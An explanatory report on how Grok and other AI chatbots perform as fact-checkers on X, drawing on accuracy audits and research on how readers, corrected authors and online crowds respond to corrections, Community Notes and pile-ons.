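The Grok account that replies on X is a product built on a model. xAI also sells access to its models through an API, which lets other software send them questions directly. Tests run through the API give only indirect evidence about the account's replies in threads, but people often cite tests of "Grok" without distinguishing the two.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published such an audit in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models through their APIs. They asked just before publishing their own article and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors.

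The published list covers 33 claims that at least one model got wrong before the article appeared, and six later mistakes. Grok got 23 of the 33 wrong. For instance, it said that an AI-generated picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances was real and that a video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv. In 27 of the 33 cases, the error was about a picture or video.

The list doesn't include the total number of questions asked, so it gives no error rate. Professional fact-checkers had also thought each claim worth an article, so the claims were harder to check than the posts people usually ask about. OpenAI objected that the API differs from the ordinary ChatGPT product, and that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. X did not respond.

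A public account can also be less accurate than a model its developer already has. In the February comparison with fact-checkers, Grok's replies on X agreed with the professionals 55 percent of the time. On the same sample, Grok 4, reached through the API, agreed with them 64 percent of the time, which was as often as the professionals agreed with each other.

Speed and cost may explain part of this. Wack and Warren found that Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply, with half the replies arriving between 45 and 75 seconds after the request. An assistant that must answer a constant stream of public requests in about a minute each has less time to search than one answering a researcher's hundred questions. xAI may also have used a cheaper model for the public replies.

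Results for other chatbots vary just as much with the product and the questions. In January, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots, including Grok, on ten false claims and found they repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). In August, NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, 2026). The two tests used different claims, so they do not show that chatbots improved between January and August.

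### How much does Grok depend on human fact-checkers?

The airport video's Community Note first appeared in a screenshot taken at 2:39 p.m. Grok began citing the note at 2:40 and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. Its answers became more accurate, though it still sometimes said the footage looked real.

Full Fact similarly found that all the models that had mistaken the fake picture of a Ryanair window for a real one answered correctly after it published its article. But the improvement was not reliable. Grok still said that an AI-generated video of a protest over living costs was real. On a claim about Zohran Mamdani, it corrected its original error but then wrongly added that he was not the mayor of New York.

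These cases are consistent with the results of a larger test, described in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The test covered 15 models and more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. Models that reasoned at length before answering did little better than those that did not. Giving models curated evidence helped far more. According to the article, most of the claims were old, so the models could do worse on breaking news.

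Grok usually has to answer before such evidence exists, as the timings from Bobek and colleagues showed. In Wack and Warren's sample, the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

Grok may also be reducing the supply of notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, a publication about online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how much people would have used Community Notes without it. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault's team also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes, but said their data could not show that Grok caused it.

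A projection from three months of data is weak evidence for a causal claim, especially since, as Indicator notes, Community Notes was already declining gently. But if the effect is real, Grok is discouraging people from producing evidence that improves its own answers. AI systems also now write some of the notes. According to Indicator, they wrote about 18 percent of the notes rated helpful in early January 2026, up from an average of 11 percent in December. When Grok cites one of these notes, readers may mistake another model's opinion for a human check on Grok's verdict.

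### Do bystanders believe the verdict?

Accuracy matters more if readers act on what they see. Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode, who study misinformation on social media, call it observational correction when people see someone else corrected and update their own beliefs. The bystanders have not defended the claim in public, so they can change their minds quietly.

In an experiment published in 2018, Bode and Vraga showed people a mock Facebook feed containing misinformation about the Zika virus. Some participants then saw accurate news stories that the platform's algorithm appeared to have selected, and others saw accurate stories posted by users. Both kinds of correction reduced false beliefs to a similar degree. The result suggests that a correction can influence onlookers even when it doesn't come from a person.

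The algorithm in that experiment only pointed to news stories, whereas an AI assistant writes the correction itself. The first large test of AI-written corrections found no benefit. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 people in the US 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines. Others also saw human fact-checks, checks by ChatGPT 3.5, or a button that revealed ChatGPT's check. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

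The main measure was discernment, the percentage of true headlines a person believes minus the percentage of false ones they believe. Someone who believes 60 percent of the true headlines and 30 percent of the false ones has a discernment of 30 points. Human fact-checks raised average discernment by 18.06 points. ChatGPT's checks lowered it by 4.50 points, but that change could be due to chance.

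ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about 13. Its poor performance on true headlines probably explains most of the result, because the human fact-checks had raised belief in true headlines by 15.63 points and hardly changed belief in false ones.

The AI's mistakes also did harm. When it called a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by 12.75 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because readers took "I don't have any information on this" as a sign that the story might be true. An assistant that hedges to be polite could have the same effect.

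People who chose to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were more likely to believe false headlines than people who did not, even when ChatGPT had correctly labelled the headlines false. This does not show that the checks caused the belief, because people may have chosen to look mostly when a headline already seemed plausible. Users who tag Grok also choose when to request a check, so it is risky to infer the effect of its replies from how those users behave afterwards.

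#### Why did a later experiment find that AI labels worked?

Hegemann got a more encouraging result in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* (September 2025). Each of the 1,450 participants, all Republicans, saw 17 posts in a mock social media feed and could like, share or comment on them. The posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them misleading and five true. Hegemann randomly gave each post either no label or a label attributed to fact-checkers, other users or AI.

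Participants engaged with 57.5 percent of the misleading posts that had no label. An AI label reduced this by 2.3 percentage points and a label from other users by 2.1. A label from fact-checkers reduced it by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The 1.3-point difference between the effects of the AI and fact-checker labels remained significant in Hegemann's further checks.

| | DeVerna and colleagues | Hegemann |
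|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,159 people from a US sample | 1,450 US Republicans |
| Checks | ChatGPT 3.5's own answers, including its mistakes | Labels attributed to AI and others, apparently all correct |
| What people judged | 40 news headlines | 17 posts endorsing statements by Trump |
| Outcome | Belief, or willingness to share | Likes, shares and comments |
| Change in discernment | −4.5 points for belief and −0.4 for sharing, neither significant | +2.9 points for labels of any kind |

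The most likely reason for the difference is that Hegemann tested how people respond to correct labels attributed to AI, while DeVerna and colleagues tested how people respond to a model that could confirm only three of 20 true headlines. Mentioning AI does not seem to have been the problem in DeVerna and colleagues' earlier study. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew that AI had been involved.

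The participants may have mattered too. Hegemann had expected AI labels to do worse than fact-checkers' labels because a 2020 study had found that AI labels made Republicans more willing to share false news. By 2025, many more people had used AI. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, a summary of the research, Hegemann (2025) suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. The experiment did not test this explanation.

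The two results may also conflict less than they seem. Sharing is the outcome in DeVerna and colleagues' study closest to the engagement that Hegemann measured. Their 95 percent interval for the effect of ChatGPT's checks on sharing discernment ran from −3.93 to +3.05 points. Hegemann's 2.9 points falls just inside that interval, so the earlier experiment could not have ruled out an effect that small.

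The effect is also small, since participants still engaged with about 55 percent of the misleading posts even with an AI label. Hegemann did not measure belief, and engagement is not a reliable measure of it. People can stop liking a post because the label embarrasses them, or comment on it because they disagree with it.

#### Does it matter which AI gives the verdict?

Renault, Mosleh and Rand's experiment is closer to what happens on X because it used Grok and Perplexity as the fact-checkers. In a survey of 1,592 people in the US, the assistants' fact-checks shifted beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Responses divided along party lines when the researchers told participants that a check came from Grok, but not when they named Perplexity. Trust in Grok also divided along party lines.

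A reply in a thread always shows its source, because the account's name is at the top. The polarised result is therefore the one that applies to Grok, and an experiment with an unnamed AI could overstate how well Grok's corrections work across parties.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave people chatbots with an obvious political leaning and found less division. They built two fact-checkers on OpenAI's GPT 5.1. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and was told to express left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and principles. Both began with a verdict and were told to cite at least three sources. Across two studies, 705 people rated their trust in political headlines, questioned a chatbot about them and then rated the headlines again.

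Participants' trust in true headlines rose and their trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's political leaning was opposed to their own. The chatbot's leaning did not change the effect for false headlines. For true headlines, a politically distant chatbot raised trust less, but only when the headline was also politically distant from the participant.

The two studies can be reconciled. A response can polarise without either party rejecting the verdict if one side moves further than the other. The chatbots in He and colleagues' study were also unfamiliar to participants, whereas many Americans already have an opinion of Grok and Elon Musk. The participants had to question the chatbot themselves, so they were more like requesters than bystanders. They could ask follow-up questions and look at the sources, while someone scrolling past a reply may see only the name and the first few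 words.

He et al. also found that the chatbots changed people's trust when the chatbots' verdicts were wrong or inconclusive. This agrees with DeVerna et al.'s results for mislabelled true headlines, although the two studies used very different models. Readers evidently do not detect bad verdicts well enough to ignore them.

If right and wrong verdicts are equally persuasive, each wrong one cancels the benefit of a right one. An assistant that is right 80 percent of the time would then improve its audience's beliefs by 60 percent as much as a perfect one (80 minus 20), and one that is right half the time would not improve them overall. Equal persuasiveness is a rough assumption, but the calculation shows why a few percentage points of accuracy matter.

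The effect of any single reply is still small, because few people read it. Suppose the library is closing for good, and Grok confirms Nadia's post in a reply that gets 20 views, the median. If the reply were as persuasive as the human fact-checks of true headlines in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, about three more of the 20 viewers would believe her than without the reply. If Grok wrongly called the post false and viewers responded as readers did to ChatGPT's mistakes, two or three fewer would believe her.

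## What does a public correction do to the person corrected?

After reading Grok's reply about the roof repairs, Nadia may now believe that the library will reopen. She may delete her post, add a follow-up or leave it alone, and she may post more or less in the following weeks. She may feel foolish, angry or grateful. What a person believes, does and feels after a correction are separate outcomes, and they may not match. Nadia could, for example, accept the correction at once but be too embarrassed to say so.

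*Changing a View Is Not Amending a Record* (2026) distinguishes between changing one's mind and publicly revising the earlier statement. Studies of corrections usually measure only one of these. A person who changes their mind without revising the post leaves the false claim in place for the next reader.

### Do corrections strengthen false beliefs?

A backfire effect occurs when a correction strengthens the false belief it targets. The idea became famous through five experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 and published in 2010. Undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read realistic news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some of the articles included a correction.

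In one experiment, participants read an article quoting President Bush defending the Iraq war in terms that might suggest Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some read a corrected version, which added that an official report had found no stockpiles. Among conservatives, 32 percent of those who read the uncorrected article agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 64 percent of those who read the correction. Among everyone else, agreement was 22 percent without the correction and 13 percent with it. The experiment had only 130 participants, 33 of them conservative, so a few people account for the doubling.

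In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) describes how this finding was misread. Only two of the five experiments showed a backfire effect, but journalists and other researchers often cited the work as proof that corrections in general are counterproductive. Nyhan now calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice".

The main reason is a much larger set of experiments in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), which tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. The researchers chose polarised issues on which corrections would be expected to backfire, but none did. In their early results, from 8,100 people and 36 issues, corrections had again backfired on the claim about Iraqi weapons, but on no other issue, and the effect disappeared when they used simpler wording (Poynter, 2016). Nyhan and Reifler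 later worked with Wood and Porter on a study in which correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made beliefs more accurate among supporters of both candidates.

According to Nyhan, corrections usually improve the accuracy of beliefs only modestly, and the improvement often fades. After Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who did had returned to its earlier level. People may also accept a fact and then interpret it to suit their politics, for example by changing whom they blame for it.

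Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work for scientific claims. Chan and Albarracín combined 245 effects from 75 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average benefit of 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Because the interval includes zero, they concluded that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation had failed on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this result came from averaging two different kinds of effect.

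One kind of comparison measures how much a correction helped, by comparing people who saw a false claim and a correction with people who saw only the claim. The other measures how much of the false belief remains, by comparing corrected people with people who never saw the claim. Suppose a claim raises belief by 1.0 standard deviation and a correction removes 0.6 of that. The first comparison shows a benefit of 0.6 and the second a residue of 0.4. Averaging the two with opposite signs gives 0.1, even though the correction removed more than half of the false belief.

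*Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends Chan and Albarracín's average by arguing that combining different measures is the purpose of a meta-analysis, and that most of the experiments reported only one of the two effects. The average may be a fair summary of the literature, but the question most relevant to Nadia is whether she would be better informed with the correction than without it, and only the first comparison answers that. Even on the pessimistic reading, the estimate is close to zero, so it doesn't show a backfire.

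Recent reviews still describe some narrower risks. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* describes how repeating a false claim in order to deny it can make the claim more familiar. People who read that "the library is closing for good" is false may later remember the claim but forget that it was false. According to the review, backfire is uncommon, but the risk remains when someone repeats misinformation without clearly marking it as false. *From emergence to amplification* (2026) cites two evidence reviews that found no backfire, and another study in which fact-checks and similar measures made people more suspicious of all information, including true information.

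A correction is therefore more likely to make Nadia's beliefs slightly more accurate, perhaps temporarily, than to harden them. But most of this evidence comes from readers. The students in the original experiments read a politician's claim and answered a survey, and nobody knew which of them had believed it. Nadia has made the claim under her own name in front of her neighbours, so she risks embarrassment by admitting the mistake in a way the students did not. Experiments on readers cannot rule out that backfire is more common among people who have already defended a claim in public.

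A correction posted in an author's own thread is much more likely to reach them than a fact-check published elsewhere. Nyhan reports that only 3 percent of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website before the 2016 election also read the fact-check.

### What do people share after a stranger corrects them?

The best-known field experiment on people who were corrected found that their behaviour got slightly worse. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) suggested that a correction might either make people think about accuracy and so share better material afterwards, or make them defensive or distracted.

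The team selected 2,000 Twitter users who had posted links to any of 11 political articles that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated false. One article claimed that Donald Trump had evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog. The team also created bot accounts that looked like ordinary people, ran them for at least three months and gave each at least 1,000 followers. The bots replied publicly to the false posts with polite messages such as "I'm uncertain about this article — it might not be true", followed by a link to Snopes.

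MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* gives the main results for the 24 hours after a correction:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the news sources that users retweeted | Down by roughly 1% |
| Partisan slant of their retweets | Up by over 1% |
| Toxic language in their retweets | Up by about 3% |
| Quality of the posts they wrote themselves | No decline |

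David Rand, one of the researchers, attributes the difference between retweets and original posts to attention. People take some time to write a post but retweet almost without thinking, so a distraction should affect retweets more. In his view, the public correction shifted users' attention from accuracy to social concerns such as embarrassment.

The pattern fits that explanation, but the experiment did not measure attention or embarrassment. Users might instead have retweeted partisan material to show their side that they were still loyal, which would also affect retweets more because they take little effort. The effects were slightly larger when the bot appeared to share the user's politics, which counts against simple hostility to the other party as the cause. Being corrected by someone on your own side may be more embarrassing or harder to dismiss.

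The effects are also very small. MIT News mentions just over 7,000 political retweets in the analysis, or a few per user. Nobody following one of these users would notice a 1 percent drop in the quality of sources across three or four retweets. The result matters mainly because quality fell even though the replies were polite and had good evidence, and because a platform might deliver millions of corrections. The analysis covers one day, so it does not show whether the change lasted.

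#### How users responded to the bots

*Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025) appears to use the same field experiment to study direct responses. Twitter's security systems interfered before the bots had reached all 2,000 users. The bots sent 1,586 corrections, of which 1,456 arrived. In some cases, the bot followed the user and liked three of their posts the day before sending the correction.

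When the bot and the user shared a party, this small gesture made the user 6.6 percentage points more likely to respond, whether by replying, liking, retweeting or deleting the false post. Most of the increase seems to have come from users resisting the correction (up 5.2 points). Positive responses rose by 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two increases was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that friendliness mostly provokes arguments.

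When a bot from the opposing party followed the user first, 18.0 percent of the corrections could not be delivered, compared with 4.5 percent when such a bot had not followed them. Martel and colleagues think many users had blocked the bot. Most people who receive a correction probably do nothing visible. The same paper cites an observational study in which users ignored 73 percent of corrections on Twitter. This silence is hard to interpret because it could come from indifference, embarrassment or not having seen the reply.

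#### Would a labelled AI have the same effect?

The experiment is a doubtful guide to Grok because its users thought a person had corrected them, and that person's profile showed a political party. A reply from an AI account might be less embarrassing, since no person seems to be looking down on the author. Caramancion reviews research suggesting that people feel less socially threatened when they act through a mediating system than when they confront someone directly, but that research concerns the person who does the correcting. Nadia can still see that Colin, a stranger, asked the question, so she knows that he doubted her and that Grok agreed with him.

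Some evidence suggests that it matters whether a bot or a user makes the correction. Burston, Sun and colleagues showed 1,576 parents false claims about the HPV vaccine. When parents saw only one claim and one correction, a bot's correction made their beliefs more accurate, but a user's did not. However, the parents were judging somebody else's claim, so they had no reason to be embarrassed.

The timing was different too. 1cademy's *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021), a set of study notes on the paper, says the bots replied about 81 days after the original posts. A stranger who questions a months-old post may seem odder than one who questions it the same afternoon. The sample was also unusual. Nadia misread a sign, whereas all the users in the study had shared flagrantly false political news. About three-quarters of them leaned conservative, and none had more than 10,000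 followers.

The bots' messages were more tentative than a typical verdict from Grok, so Grok's effect might be worse. The experiment is therefore a reason to measure what people do after a feed assistant corrects them, but its percentages should not be applied to Grok.

### Do authors change after a Community Note?

Community Notes provide much more data on real authors. They are also closer to Grok's replies in that no individual user signs the correction.

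The clearest effect is that the person corrected becomes more likely to delete the post. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), an earlier paper led by Yuwei Chuai, compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below 0.4, the helpfulness score a note had to reach before X displayed it. These posts should be similar in other ways, so a sudden jump in deletions at the threshold is probably due to the display of the note. The odds that the author deleted the post were 103.4 percent higher when X displayed the note. If 10 percent of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, this would raise the share to about 18 percent, and most would still leave the post up.

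Deletion is hard to interpret as well. It may mean that the author accepts the correction, or just that she wants an embarrassing post gone. It also removes the chance to tell people who saw the post what was wrong with it. In Nadia's case, posting a short follow-up saying that the library will reopen would be more useful to her neighbours than deleting the post.

A displayed note does not seem to change what most authors post next. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note. They compared 29,049 posts with displayed notes to 28,886 similar posts on which contributors had proposed a note that X never displayed. They estimated the note's effect as the difference between the two groups' changes in posting over the period.

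After an account's first displayed note, its number of original posts fell by 0.1 percent (95 percent interval −2.7 to +2.6). The number of posts that a GPT model classified as misleading rose by 3.8 percent and their share of all posts fell slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Later notes on the same account made no detectable difference to how much it posted.

The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material beforehand reacted differently. After a note, they published 10.2 percent more posts than the comparison group (95 percent interval 3.6 to 17.2). Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3 percent, but this result was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. The share of their posts that were misleading did not detectably change, so they seem to have posted more often without changing the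 kind of material they posted.

This could be defiance, or it could be that controversy brings attention, which encourages people to post. Chuai and colleagues could not see whether the people corrected had read the notes or how they felt about them. They found no significant difference between cases where moral outrage in the replies increased around the time the note appeared and cases where it did not.

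*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports instead that people post less often after receiving a note and that their posts show more careful thinking. The results may disagree because a note can appear only after someone has posted, so the days just before it tend to be busy. Posting then usually falls back to normal whether or not the note has any effect. Chuai and colleagues' comparison group showed the same drop, so they could subtract it, which makes their result on the quantity of posts more convincing.

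It is also compatible with the Twitter experiment, since neither study found an overall change in the posts people wrote themselves. Mosleh and colleagues saw a decline only in reposts, which Chuai and colleagues left out, so that finding still needs a larger test.

#### Do corrected authors lose followers?

On average, accounts do not lose followers when a community note is displayed on one of their posts. Bobek and Pröllochs (2025), in *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*, tracked daily follower counts around 3,516 posts from 2,142 accounts. A displayed note changed daily growth by 0.01 percentage points, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.16. For an account with 10,000 followers, that is one extra follower a day, and the data are compatible with anything from 14 fewer to 16 more.

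A few subgroups showed small losses. When a note appeared on the same day as the post, accounts with more followers than the median grew 0.08 percentage points more slowly per day, but the slowdown did not show up in their total follower counts. According to the review of earlier research, some authors, especially those with small followings, gained followers after a note.

Bobek and Pröllochs suggest two explanations. People may follow an account because they like the person or share their politics, rather than because they expect accuracy. Notes may also come too late for most followers to see them, since half of a post's views occur within about 80 minutes and the median note in the study's data took 16 hours to appear. Grok's replies appear sooner than notes but are harder to find.

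These figures are weak evidence about Nadia's reputation on Elm Street, because the noted accounts in the study had an average of about 800,000 followers and the sample excluded anyone with 500 or fewer. A neighbour may also keep following Nadia out of politeness but take her next warning less seriously. Nadia may have less incentive to delete her post when the correction comes from Grok. A note stays attached to the post and embarrasses its author in front of each new reader, while she can easily ignore a reply under Colin's comment.

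### Losing face in front of an audience

In a 1955 essay, the sociologist Erving Goffman used "face" for the favourable image of themselves that people claim in front of others. In her post, Nadia presents herself as someone who knows what is happening in her town and cares about it. A correction embarrasses her by making her look misinformed, and it could also make her seem not to care if readers conclude that she was trying to cause trouble.

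Goffman observed that people usually help each other save face. Repairing a mistake takes up to four moves: somebody points it out, the person who made it apologizes or explains, the others accept this, and the person thanks them. Grok's reply is the first move. Nadia can make the second by saying that she misread the sign, but the third may never come, because the assistant often does not answer and Colin may have left. Her apology would then be the last message in the exchange.

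Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed the idea of face in their theory of politeness, first published in 1978. They divided it into positive face, the wish for others to approve of us, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. A public correction directly threatens positive face. It may also threaten negative face by pressuring the person corrected to respond.

Martel and colleagues found some sign of that pressure in a survey experiment with 1,606 Twitter users. Participants imagined receiving either a correction or an ordinary comment. Those who imagined a correction agreed more strongly, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale, that other users would expect them to reply. The two groups did not detectably differ in how obligated they themselves felt to reply.

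Brown and Levinson proposed that the seriousness of a threat to face depends on three things added together:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

Here *D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is how serious the culture considers the act. The formula is a way of thinking about politeness and has no natural units. It is awkward to apply to Grok because Nadia has no relationship with the assistant, and it is unclear what it would mean for her to have power over an AI account that belongs to the platform. The formula also includes only a speaker and a hearer, but much of the threat in a thread comes from everyone else who can read it.

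Research on humiliation gives the audience a larger role. In 1991, the psychologist Donald Klein described humiliation as a relationship between a humiliator, a victim and witnesses. In later experiments with imagined scenarios, Liesbeth Mann and colleagues found that people expected an insult to feel more humiliating when the onlookers laughed. So an audience means that more people know about the mistake, and the victim can also see from their reaction how far her standing has fallen.

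Other work distinguishes humiliation from emotions like shame. People who feel ashamed tend to think they deserve the criticism, while people who feel humiliated typically think the treatment is unjust. This suggests the same verdict could produce different feelings depending on how it came about. If Nadia concludes that she made a mistake, she may be embarrassed for an evening. She is more likely to feel humiliated if she thinks Colin set her up, or if Grok is wrong and her neighbours believe it.

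Most of this research concerns insults, rejection and degrading treatment, which are harsher than an ordinary factual correction, so it doesn't show that such corrections humiliate people. But researchers do take the possible harm seriously. Martel and colleagues decided not to tell the Twitter users afterwards that they had been in an experiment, because the team could not message them privately. They judged that telling them in public, where followers could see that they had been part of a study of false news, would violate their privacy and do more harm than leaving them uninformed.

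### Would a private correction work better?

The obvious way to avoid the effects of an audience is to address the person privately. MIT News compares the Twitter corrections with another project by some of the same researchers, in which Pennycook, Epstein, Mosleh and others (2021) studied reminders to think about accuracy. In their survey, people were 19.3 percentage points more likely to say they would share a headline if it suited their politics, but only 5.9 points more likely if it was true. Neutral reminders about accuracy, which people read privately, improved the quality of the news they shared.

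Private reminders thus improved sharing and public corrections slightly worsened it, but the two treatments differed in more than visibility. The bots questioned a particular post, while the reminders accused no one. A private message saying "your post about the veteran is false" might also have made people defensive, and a general public reminder might have been harmless. To isolate the effect of the audience, an experiment would have to send people the same correction of the same post, randomly choosing whether each person received it privately or in the thread.

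The most encouraging results for private correction come from conversations with AI. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence they found convincing, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds with one group, and discussed something unrelated with a comparison group. In the first group, belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

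That effect is far larger and longer-lasting than that of most corrections, and it changed beliefs that many psychologists had considered almost impossible to change. A short public reply from Grok lacks nearly everything that the participants received, so it may not have the same effect.

| | The private dialogues | A typical reply in a thread |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | Participants agreed to take part | The author did not ask for a correction |
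| **The person's reasons** | Participants explained what they believed and why | The assistant sees the post and rarely knows why the author believes it |
| **Tailoring** | The model answered those particular reasons | The reply addresses the claim in general |
| **Exchanges** | Three rounds, with a chance to object each time | Usually one reply |
| **Length and time** | Detailed arguments over several minutes | A few sentences that readers can skim in seconds |
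| **Audience** | No bystanders | Anyone who opens the thread |
| **Third party** | Nobody else involved | A requester, who may be hostile |
| **Admitting a change of mind** | Moving a slider that only the researchers saw | Posting an admission or deleting the post |
| **Available evidence** | Mostly long-running theories with a large record | Often news from the same day |

The study did not vary each of these features separately, so it cannot show how much weaker a reply's effect would be without any one of them. It also did not measure whether people posted differently afterwards. It shows that an AI can change a firmly held belief under favourable conditions.

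In a 2025 follow-up, Esther Boissin and colleagues tested whether it mattered that the arguments came from an AI. A language model wrote all the messages, but they told some of the 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was a human expert. Belief fell by similar amounts in both groups, so an AI label need not weaken a correction, at least in private. But "Grok" is a more loaded label than "AI", and responses to fact-checks under that name divided along party lines.

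## When does a correction feed a pile-on?

Colin's question and Grok's reply add two posts to Nadia's thread, which probably wouldn't upset her much. Two hundred strangers calling her a liar would be much worse. A pile-on happens when many people criticise or mock one person at once, so that the person faces far more hostility than any one of them intended.

### How a pile-on forms

People who join a pile-on often can't see how large it is. *The View from the Other Side* (2017), a study of the Reddit forum Kotaku in Action, points out that critics often write privately, so a sender may not know that the target is getting hundreds of similar messages. The target can feel threatened even if no single message contains a serious threat. Public replies are easier to see, but someone who answers Nadia from the top of the thread may not scroll down far enough to see the 150 replies already there.

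A pile-on can form without anyone organising it. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), a paper on the harassment of researchers, describes how a prominent person calls someone out and followers join in over time without having agreed to. Many of them want praise from the prominent person and from each other. The prominent person may never send an abusive message, and so avoids a ban.

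The Stanford psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin ran six experiments with 3,377 people to study what observers think of people who criticize an offensive post (de Witte, 2018). In one, participants saw a photograph of a charity worker making an obscene gesture beside a sign asking for silence and respect at Arlington National Cemetery. Participants approved of a single comment condemning the post, but judged that comment more negatively when many other people had written the same thing. They thought less of the critics even when the offender was a white supremacist, although they felt less sympathy for him.

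So early critics lost approval because of comments that other people later added independently. The same could happen to Colin, whose question looks reasonable on its own but much less reasonable above a hundred insults.

*Viral outrage* (Sawaoka, 2019) also found that observers react to a growing number of critics in two opposing ways. Condemning the offender seemed more normal to them, which increased their own outrage, but the criticism also seemed excessive, which increased their sympathy. The Psychologist describes the same pattern in seven studies with 3,406 participants. Pity therefore doesn't reliably stop a pile-on, and people who feel it may just close the thread. Observers might pity Nadia sooner, because she only misread a sign, while all these experiments used offensive posts.

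*Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* suggests that condemnation by a few critics could spread as people come across it and join in, which makes it more visible and draws in others. The paper offers this as a possible explanation of online shaming and calls for experiments to test it.

Likes and shares may also teach people to express more outrage. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets to detect outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They defined outrage as feelings such as anger or disgust, together with a wish to blame or punish, in response to a perceived moral violation. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day.

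In two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter, feedback also increased outrage. But an effect this small can't explain why one thread turns nasty overnight. It matters more for what people learn to post over months. Brady and colleagues also found that people adjust to the norms around them. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was more common, users' outrage depended less on the feedback they got.

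### Which steps could a verdict change?

Nadia did nothing immoral by misunderstanding a sign, but many people would be outraged if she had invented the closure to frighten her neighbours. A verdict of "false" is probably most dangerous to her when readers take it to mean that she lied.

The closest evidence from real threads concerns Community Notes. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) found more moral outrage in the replies to misleading posts, both political and non-political, after X displayed a note on them. Most of the anger seems to have been about the post rather than the note, since replies that mentioned the note had a lower average outrage score (0.015) than those that didn't (0.026).

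Far fewer people see a typical Grok reply than see a displayed note, so one verdict from Grok should provoke less outrage than one note. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the other ways a verdict might affect a pile-on are also largely untested.

| Step | How a verdict could speed it up | How a verdict could slow it down | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone challenges the post | Tagging Grok takes a few words and may feel safer than arguing | The requester might otherwise have written an insult | Caramancion counted attacks on requesters, but not what they would have posted without Grok |
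| Readers decide that the author did wrong | They may read "false" as proof of dishonesty | "True", or an innocent explanation of the mistake, gives them less reason to be angry | Outrage rose after Community Notes appeared; no equivalent test of Grok |
| The criticism spreads | Critics can share the verdict as evidence | Few people see most of Grok's replies | Researchers have counted views in threads, but not views of screenshots |
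| Critics collect likes | A verdict in their favour may make their posts more popular | It may persuade some readers to stop rewarding a false accusation | Brady and colleagues tested feedback on outrage, but not the effect of an AI's verdict |
| Readers notice the crowd | Repeated verdicts make the crowd look larger | Readers may start to pity the author | Sawaoka tested reactions to human critics |

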